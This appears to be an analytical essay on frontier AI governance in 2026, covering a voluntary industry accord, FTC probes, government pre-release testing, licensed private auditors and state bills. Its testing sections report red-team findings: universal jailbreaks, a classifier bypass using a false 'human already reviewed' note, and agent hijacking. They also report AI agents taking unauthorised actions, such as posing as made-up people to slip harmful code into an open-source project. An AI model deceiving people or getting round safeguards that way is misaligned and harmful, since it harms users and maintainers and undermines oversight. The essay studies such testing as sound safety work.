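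### Arguments for and against the accord

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a step towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI but warned that other questions remained unanswered. Several signatories also treated it as a starting point, including Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who both called it "a start".

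The general case for voluntary measures is that they let companies try different methods before a legislature picks one. Wang and colleagues criticize the 2023 pledges but accept this argument, adding that companies can concentrate on goals other than avoiding legal trouble. The speed of AI progress strengthens the argument. Duball reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, considered an earlier congressional task force's AI recommendations already "rendered obsolete".

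Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects mainly that companies can decide how much oversight they get (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). This seems to describe the pact's text accurately. Under the first layer, a company chooses its controls and the auditor checks whether they work, so a careful audit of weak controls would find that they worked as the company intended.

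At the G7 meeting in the summer of 2026, AI companies proposed setting standards jointly with governments. An earlier Brookings commentary, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but what they agree on isn't enforceable.

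Other critics doubt that audits address the main problem. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, called for legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, whose harms fall on the public. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, covered the accord alongside Team Human, a new movement that goes further and demands an international agreement to slow AI down. None of the accord's four layers would make a company slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*"

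The administration did have ways to pressure the signatories. In June it had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. But it had much less success in making a new law look likely. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, yet Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked over bills that would make such duties binding. So the companies had little reason to think that breaking the accord would make a law more likely. They may have signed mainly for other reasons, such as to reassure the public after the incidents or to stay on good terms with the president.

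### When breaking a promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company uses it to win customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

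Suppose a developer tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls, and a hospital buys the model partly for that reason. If no audit took place, the FTC would have a good case against the developer. Its case would be weaker if the developer had only signed an accord at the White House and never mentioned it to customers, because it would be harder to show that the promise influenced a purchase.

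The penalties usually take time. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can negotiate or impose an order and seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine. In 2019, after the FTC found that Facebook had violated the resulting order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. Eight years is a long time in frontier AI, so the threat of a similar penalty would probably do little to influence the launch of a particular model.

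Deception law is also easier to enforce against precise promises than vague ones. A court could establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had "empowered" its safety teams, as the 2023 signatories promised to do. The companies that publish the most detailed commitments therefore give the FTC the most to use against them, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less or use vaguer language. The FTC would also find it hard to argue that a developer had misled later customers if the developer openly loosened its framework before acting on the change.

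### The FTC's investigation

The FTC began looking into AI developers in the summer of 2026, before the accord. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

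The two companies can't simply decline these demands, as they could with everything else they had agreed to. A company can challenge a subpoena, but if it loses and still refuses, a court can order it to comply. The FTC can therefore obtain internal evidence that no pledge would bring out. On the day of the accord, for example, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Emails about such warnings would matter to the FTC if they contradicted what OpenAI was telling its customers at the time.

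The FTC can also act without a broken promise if it proves that a practice is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Poor security that exposes users' private data could meet this test. A settlement might then require a security programme and regular outside assessments, as FTC orders often do, with penalties if the company fell short. This could make a duty similar to the accord's third layer binding on one company. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

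But consumer law is a poor fit for many of the dangers that safety frameworks cover. The FTC has no general power to approve a model before release, and no law defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The agency would struggle to act against a dangerous model that a company used only internally and never described to customers. If a model harmed people who had never used it, the FTC would have to show that a law about consumers covered their injuries. Victims can sometimes sue. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over its models' hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit relies on a state law against computer intrusion, so the plaintiffs don't need to show that OpenAI broke a pledge.

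The FTC's chairman also has a leading role in the task force that negotiates with the companies over the accord. This may give the task force's requests more weight than the accord has, since Anthropic and OpenAI know that one of the negotiators leads the agency investigating them. This dual role also creates the problem that Brito saw in informal threats. If the FTC dropped its investigation after a company agreed to a new commitment, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the evidence had been weak or the agency was rewarding the company for cooperating.

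## Government testing of models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to turn the 2023 promise to share information into direct access for government testers. In agreements announced on 29 August 2024, they promised the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind. They were memoranda of understanding, which aren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

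After the institute became CAISI, the government renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to NIST, the agreements also cover assessments after release and allow testing in classified facilities.

### How a test works

Testers need more access than customers get because they test both what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could have answered correctly. So developers often give them a second version of the model without the safeguards.

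In 2025 Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger safeguards. Anthropic also gave the testers design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the live scores of its classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations for harmful content.

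American testers concentrate on risks to national security, mainly cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. They ask the model exam-style questions, give it tasks to carry out with software tools, and have specialists watch it work to find the limits of its abilities. Other agencies lend experts. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, the National Security Agency helped with the cyber tests and the National Institutes of Health helped with the biological ones.

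The testers share their findings with the developer, ideally before the launch. Staff from other US agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The public sees only what the testers or the company choose to publish, and in the United States this has shrunk. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. The administration also wrote voluntary hacking tests under that month's executive order. When it finalised them in August, officials didn't immediately say how they would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen,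 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

The company then decides whether to release the model. It can launch before the testers finish, and NIST's description of the May 2026 agreements doesn't mention a duty to wait. The testers can continue after the launch, but any flaw they find then is already in a product people are using.

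### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The American and British AI safety institutes each ran their own tests on OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. They compared it with four earlier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, to see how much it added to what was already available. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports the results.

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best earlier model |
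|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber security challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber security challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (average score) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

On most tests, o1 did about as well as the earlier models or worse. The exception was cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the earlier models had solved. The American testers also found that its answers to biology questions improved when they connected it to specialist software, especially on DNA and protein sequences.

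The testers said that a version of o1 better adapted to tools might score higher. The version OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they had to rewrite their prompts and add ways for it to recover from errors. They called all their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

OpenAI received the findings before release, but the public didn't see them until 18 December, nearly two weeks after the launch. The British institute didn't publish its biological results. NIST's summary reports no changes that OpenAI made in response to the tests, partly because they measured o1's abilities and didn't look for holes in its safeguards. The two governments gained their own measurements of a leading model, tested under the same conditions as its competitors, and no longer had to rely on OpenAI's scores.

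### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

Tests of safeguards have had more visible effects. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which were then in development. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards for almost any harmful request.

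OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the unusually deep access the company gave UK AISI to test its safeguards. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans abusive accounts so that the testers could keep trying. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5's release in August.

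The institute's staff submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. The staff found, for example, that some product settings let malicious content in or out without moderation, and OpenAI changed those settings. OpenAI also improved its monitoring systems against the universal jailbreaks that the institute had found. Towards the end of the testing, an attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

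OpenAI doesn't date each repair, so it may have made some of them only after ChatGPT Agent's launch in July. The company also ran its own tests and hired other outside testers, who might have found some of the same flaws. But the institute's staff had tools that real attackers lack, and they probably found at least some problems earlier than anyone else would have.

Government testers got past an early version of Anthropic's classifiers for models such as Claude Opus 4 by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. In response, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks rather than just that method. Anthropic says testers found flaws both before and after release, but it doesn't specify when they found each one.

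CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent only after OpenAI had released the product, which can use a computer and log in to websites for its user. CAISI's staff had received early access, which helped them understand how the system worked. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

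So companies will sometimes make substantial repairs without legal pressure. But these companies wanted to know about the flaws, because a jailbreak or a hijacked account would embarrass them and harm their customers, and neither reports that a fix delayed a launch. The cases are therefore not evidence of what a developer would do if government testers found a danger that it could remove only by giving up months of sales.

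### Why companies take part

Testing agreements give companies benefits they can't easily get elsewhere, such as help from officials with classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency and Anthropic also developed a classifier to detect nuclear misuse, and Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that it is already running on conversations with Claude. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that agencies could also share intelligence about hackers and advice on protecting model weights from theft.

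Testing also saves companies money, since the public pays for the government's specialists, and companies can advertise the results. OpenAI lists greater adoption of AI among the benefits of the 2025 tests and says outside analysis builds trust in its systems. The prospect of government sales is probably another motive, though it is hard to separate from the others. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and a company that wants to sell to federal agencies has good reason to stay friendly with the officials who assess its models.

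Companies also hope that voluntary testing will head off stricter rules. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the first agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. Similarly, three more companies signed in May 2026, in the same week that the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of all frontier models before release. The companies must have started negotiating before that report, so it can't have been the only reason they signed. But they knew that Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, had alarmed officials.

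In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI asks for a stronger CAISI to lead the testing of advanced models as part of a single national regime. One set of federal rules would be easier for OpenAI to follow than a different set in each state. CSET says the shared standards that such work could produce would help courts decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, and help American officials argue that foreign governments needn't regulate American companies too.

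Some opponents of regulation like the voluntary system. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) warns that if companies needed official approval to release a model, an administration could demand anything in return. It might begin by asking for protections against cyber attacks and end by asking why a model disagreed with federal policy. Loesel prefers the existing tests, in which companies voluntarily give CAISI their most capable new models a few weeks before release. This would limit abuse by officials, but it relies on companies continuing to cooperate when the results are inconvenient.

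### How Britain lost access in September 2026

The UK AI Security Institute dates from November 2023, when developers and governments at the first AI safety summit agreed on testing. Developers have since let the institute test many models before release, always voluntarily. The institute costs about eight times as much to run as its US counterpart, CAISI, and Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

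None of this guaranteed access. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and biological research, to selected American organisations without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. That same week the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

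Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. Later that month, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to three models the companies had launched two days earlier: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

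A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request for a US review before UK testing, and Henry de Zoete, director of the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

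The policy doesn't explain everything. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the British institute was able to test Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected American organisations after a US government review. American testers may have finished with Mythos 5 by then, or officials may have become stricter since, but no public account confirms either explanation.

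On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had soon reversed its request, so companies could again give the British institute early access. The Straits Times carried the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but the White House and the two companies had not yet responded to questions about it.

Britain had little leverage over the companies or Washington. It couldn't fine Anthropic for withholding the model, because the arrangement was voluntary. The American government only had to ask, and Anthropic had a strong reason to take the request seriously, since the Commerce Department had used export controls against its models in June. The British institute could still test a model later, but it would have missed the weeks when a company can most easily change the safeguards.

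### Can testers criticise the companies they depend on?

A tester that needs a company's permission to test each new model has a reason to avoid criticizing the company publicly. It might leave an embarrassing result out of a summary, soften the wording, or report the result only to the company. Outsiders would struggle to notice because they can't repeat the test.

The terms of private testing show how such dependence works. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR (2026) says it worked unpaid and had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR deserves credit for disclosing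 these terms. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed a criticism, but readers can't compare the draft with the final version.

The British institute has shown that a government tester can publish bad news. In cyber tests it reported in summer 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. Ticong describes one agent that tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by posing as made-up people to win a maintainer's approval. A human rejected the code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards, and it said the set-up didn't reflect commercial use. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its monitoring.

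A few weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. There is only weak evidence that this was retaliation, despite how it looks. The White House request could also explain the decision, and Anthropic had made changes in response to the earlier findings. Even so, a cautious tester might now wonder whether it would lose access after its next critical report.

American testers also face pressure from their own government. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to report informally to a White House office. In the story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being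 closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

The center receives $10 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of training one leading model. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center could use both, and the request may be sincere, but it also means that one of the companies the center tests is lobbying for its budget. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports. Without them, Congress can't easily judge whether the center is being too gentle with the companies.

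The testers haven't directly answered the charge that they soften their findings. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* comes closest, saying that the work is meant to inform governments about the risks and help developers strengthen their systems, and that it depended on in-depth access to private tools and details of the safeguards. This is a reasonable defence of working closely with companies, because if a private report gets a dangerous flaw fixed before launch, the public is safer even if it never hears about the flaw. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office likewise stressed that the institute continued to work closely with the company. Neither statement explains what the institute would do if a developer refused to fix a serious problem. The institute's report on Mythos 5 is better evidence of its independence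 than any of its statements about cooperation.

A legal right to test models, such as the EU AI Office has, would make testers less dependent on companies' goodwill. They could publish criticism without risking their access to the next model, though they would still need the company's help to understand how its safeguards work. The right needn't include the power to block a release, which is what Loesel mainly fears.

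## Private auditors licensed by the state

A legislature can also reward developers for accepting outside oversight. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that licensed private auditors certify developers, who would then be protected from some lawsuits.

These lawsuits are tort claims, in which the victim of a wrong such as negligence sues for compensation. For example, if a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer, arguing that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the attack. Ball thinks some such liability almost certainly exists already, though courts or legislatures still have to decide how far it extends.

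### How Ball's scheme would work

The legislature creates a commission. In a federal version, officials such as the director of NIST would sit on it alongside members chosen by Congress and the president. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body writes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants certification picks a body, meets its standards and undergoes an annual audit.

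A certified developer gets a safe harbour from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. A hospital harmed this way could still sue the criminal, but could sue the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbour doesn't cover breaches of consumer protection or civil rights law, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people.

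The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that stops meeting its standards. The commission can revoke the licence of a body that behaves negligently, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer certified by that body then loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, but it is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, because a disaster at one client would expose the others to lawsuits.

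Ball wants the commission to license several bodies so they can try different methods and specialise, for example in models with openly published weights. He distrusts a single government regulator, partly because professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, could lobby it to hold the technology back. He also doubts Congress would fund such a regulator properly. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has lacked money even though both parties support its work.

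### What the state has to offer

The state's leverage in this scheme comes from its own courts. It offers to remove a risk that its law creates, so the offer is worth more to a developer that fears being sued. A developer opts in when

s × L > C,

where L is the liability it expects each year without the safe harbour, s is the share of L that the safe harbour removes, and C is the full cost of certification.

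Suppose a developer sees a 4% chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit over a major misuse of its model. Its expected loss is $200 million a year. Smaller claims and lawyers' fees add $50 million, bringing the total, L, to $250 million. If the safe harbour removes 80% of this, it saves the developer $200 million a year. The audit costs $20 million, and the auditor requires safeguards that cost another $80 million. The developer saves a net $100 million, so it opts in.

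If the auditor also requires the delay from the earlier example, in which extra tests cost a developer $1 billion with each year's new model, certification costs $1.1 billion a year. The developer then won't seek certification unless it expects more than $1.375 billion a year in liability. So a safe harbour would probably get companies to take moderate precautions, but is unlikely to get one to delay its best model.

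A careful developer might already have the $80 million of safeguards, in which case certification would cost it only $20 million. A careless developer would have to buy them, but it would also have more to fear from lawsuits. If the difference in cost matters more than the difference in lawsuit risk, the scheme will mostly certify companies that were already fairly safe and change little about how they behave.

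### Regulatory markets

Ball drew on an idea by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when they first proposed it and later co-founded Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) suggested that governments license private regulators and let them compete for business. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) developed the plan in response to two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry bodies can write such requirements, but doing so often involves choices about values, and voters can't hold the industry accountable for those choices.

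Under this plan, the government decides what outcome it wants and private regulators work out how to achieve it. For example, the government might want high confidence that terrorists can't use frontier models to make biological weapons. A panel of experts would license private regulators that could test models well enough to provide that confidence. By a set date, every frontier developer would have to hire one of them. Developers could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but every regulator would have to achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence.

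The main difference from Ball's scheme is that developers must hire a regulator. The developer that stayed out of his scheme because of the $1 billion delay could not stay out of this one. But imposing this duty would take more political will than offering companies a benefit. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related mixture, in which government and industry set standards together and a market of private firms audits compliance.

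Regulatory markets may suit frontier AI less well than other industries. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators. They also hope that regulatory markets will reduce the government's work, since it could oversee five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so there might be as many regulators as developers, and overseeing the regulators would then be nearly as much work as overseeing the developers directly.

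### How California's bill lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a more generous version of Ball's scheme. The state attorney general would designate private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer and the companies that used it would have a complete defence to a lawsuit, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The defence would apply whether or not the harm came from misuse.

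Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, stood to gain from it because it hoped to become one of the certifiers. Ball was a fellow there when he published his framework. Neither fact shows that the idea is wrong.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that April, was highly critical of the bill. In its example, a company puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious faults in their certified AI. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the AI's developer. Ball's version would at least let them sue the company. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, mainly because they found its standards vague and thought it excluded industry expertise.

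McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had been careful, but the victim could present evidence that the developer hadn't been. By January 2026, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature, a new state commission would designate the certifiers.

The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the presumption. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This adds little, because companies could already tell a court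 that they had followed good standards, as lawyers for consumers pointed out during the debate.

The table applies each version of the benefit to the invented developer, which expects $250 million a year in liability and would pay $100 million for certification. The shares are also invented.

| Legal benefit | Share of liability removed | Saving a year | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | 80% | $200 million | $100 million gain |
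| Rebuttable presumption | 50% | $125 million | $25 million gain |
| Audit counts as evidence | 10% | $25 million | $75 million loss |

On these figures, the developer wouldn't seek an audit under the final law unless it had another reason. The companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to hire outside auditors, for example.

Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, unregistered auditors may not audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California would be adding its own.

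### Bills in other states

Ohio's H.B. 628, introduced in December 2025, is closer to Ball's plan. The attorney general would license the verifiers. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note*, developers wouldn't have to seek verification but might do so for protection against civil liability. The bill's text was still unchanged in late February 2026, when *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) summarised it for legislators.

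Virginia has only ordered a study. In April 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a bill that tells a legislative commission to evaluate a framework for independent verifiers. Fathom (2026) celebrated it as the first state law to advance the idea and reported that it passed 84–14 and 40–0. So neither California nor Virginia, the two states that have legislated, has given developers a safe harbour.

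Even if Ohio passed its bill, a developer might still face lawsuits in other states, because tort law in the United States is mostly state law. This is one reason Ball would prefer a federal version. A draft bill in Congress by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would use state-licensed verifiers for audits, according to the software company Airia.

### Would auditors compete to be lenient?

A company that pays its own auditor can switch to another if the first is too strict. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis warned that this could start a race to the bottom. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

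Hadfield and Clark blame weak government oversight. The rating agencies had legal protection from liability for mistaken ratings, and no public body formally supervised them. They also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Before the crashes, American aviation officials had let Boeing's staff do much of the certification work, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate. An independent auditor should do better than a company's own employees. But if Ball is right that legislatures underfund regulators, his commission may also lack the staff to catch a lenient auditor.

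In their earlier paper, Clark and Hadfield found more hopeful lessons in private certification of medical devices and in Britain's system of approved regulators for legal services. Private oversight can work, but much depends on how the government pays and supervises the overseers.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which private regulators choose between good and poor testing, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safe to be. Good testing costs more than regulators can earn back from the companies, so without government incentives they choose poor testing. Paying them a bounty for every unsafe company they catch doesn't solve this, because once good testing deters unsafe behaviour, regulators have no bounties to collect and cut back on testing. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed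 unsafe behaviour.

The threat of losing a licence works similarly, since an auditor keeps its income until the government catches it missing something. Both methods require a government that can catch auditors' mistakes. The model also has 50 regulators and 50 companies, whereas in frontier AI one developer might provide most of an auditor's income, which would make the auditor more reluctant to fail that developer.

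Under Ball's rule, all of a lax auditor's clients lose their protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid such auditors. But the commission might hesitate to expose several leading companies to lawsuits because of one auditor's lapse, so here too smaller penalties would be more credible. California's law, for instance, provides for suspending an auditor's designation as well as ending it. It also forbids auditors to accept fees that depend on the result, but a company can still decline to rehire a strict auditor the next year.

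### Compensation for victims

A safe harbour leaves some victims unable to sue anyone who can pay. The hospital in the example could sue the criminal, but it might never find him, and he probably couldn't cover the damage.

Ball argues that tort law serves victims poorly anyway. Only about half of the money awarded reaches them, and most of the rest goes on lawyers and administration. The federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% to them. Juries also award very different sums for similar harms, and so few cases go to trial that developers learn little about what the law requires. But these are better arguments for a compensation fund than for a safe harbour alone, and Ball's scheme doesn't include a fund.

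He also compares AI to telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks making developers pay for every misuse of AI would destroy the industry. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company can do little about fraud without listening to calls, while AI developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use them. Ball himself says developers should take primary responsibility for safeguards that include such monitoring.

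A legislature could limit the harm to victims by choosing the rebuttable presumption, which Ball accepts as a weaker alternative. It could also cap the safe harbour, and Ball suggests that full protection might apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. But a cap would make certification less attractive. If it excluded the $5 billion lawsuit in the example, the developer would save at most $50 million a year and wouldn't opt in.

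### Where lawsuits are a small threat

If the invented developer thought the chance of the $5 billion lawsuit was 0.5% instead of 4%, its expected liability would fall to $75 million. The safe harbour would then save it $60 million, which is less than certification would cost. A start-up with $200 million in assets would have even less reason to join, because it can't lose more than it owns. For the same reason, the largest disasters add little to a developer's expected liability once the damage exceeds what it could pay.

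Ball also thinks that banks, hospitals and other customers in regulated industries may prefer certified developers, and that this could matter more to companies than an ordinary fine. California's law will test the idea, since the main benefit an audit there can now offer is a better reputation. But the law requires the state to announce prominently that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, which may make the audits less useful for advertising.

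A legislature could instead make lawsuits a bigger threat. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied on negligence claims to enforce its safety rules, and a law like it would make a safe harbour more valuable. Or the legislature could make audits compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark propose, and then it would not need to offer protection from lawsuits.

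## Joint public-private development projects

A government can help build or finance AI instead of supervising the companies that do. As a partner, it can negotiate for seats on a board, early information about training plans and a contract it can cancel. But it also gains an interest in the project's success, which makes some penalties harder to use.

Suppose a government owned 5% of the invented developer, the share that Sam Altman suggested for American companies. If it fined the developer $1.5 billion, the government's shares would lose about $75 million in value, far less than the fine it collected. If it imposed a six-month ban that cost the company $5 billion, the government would lose about $250 million as a shareholder and collect nothing, but that is still a small sum for a large state. The political damage would probably matter more, because ministers who have announced a national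 project will not want to suspend it.

### Belfield's allied partnership

In 2024, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a joint project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He expected a single frontier training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computers for it to cost about ten times as much. Few companies could afford this alone. He concedes that the case for the project would be much weaker if better algorithms or a slowdown in returns from larger models broke the trend of rising costs.

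The partners would be the United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan has five phases.

1. **Agreement.** The governments commit money to a pilot and choose the companies that will build it. Other buyers will already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the partnership promises in advance to buy the next one. The US government secures land, permits and electricity, and its security agencies protect the site.
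2. **Pilot.** The partnership trains a frontier model and tests it before, during and after training. It then offers access over the internet, or transfers the weights to a licensed body in each country. Monitors check that these bodies don't copy the model or train it to do dangerous things.
3. **Growth.** If the pilot succeeds, the partners build a bigger cluster with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. They decide each time whether to continue.
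4. **Absorbing the other developers.** Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a set period. Other buyers get them once the partnership has moved on to the next generation.
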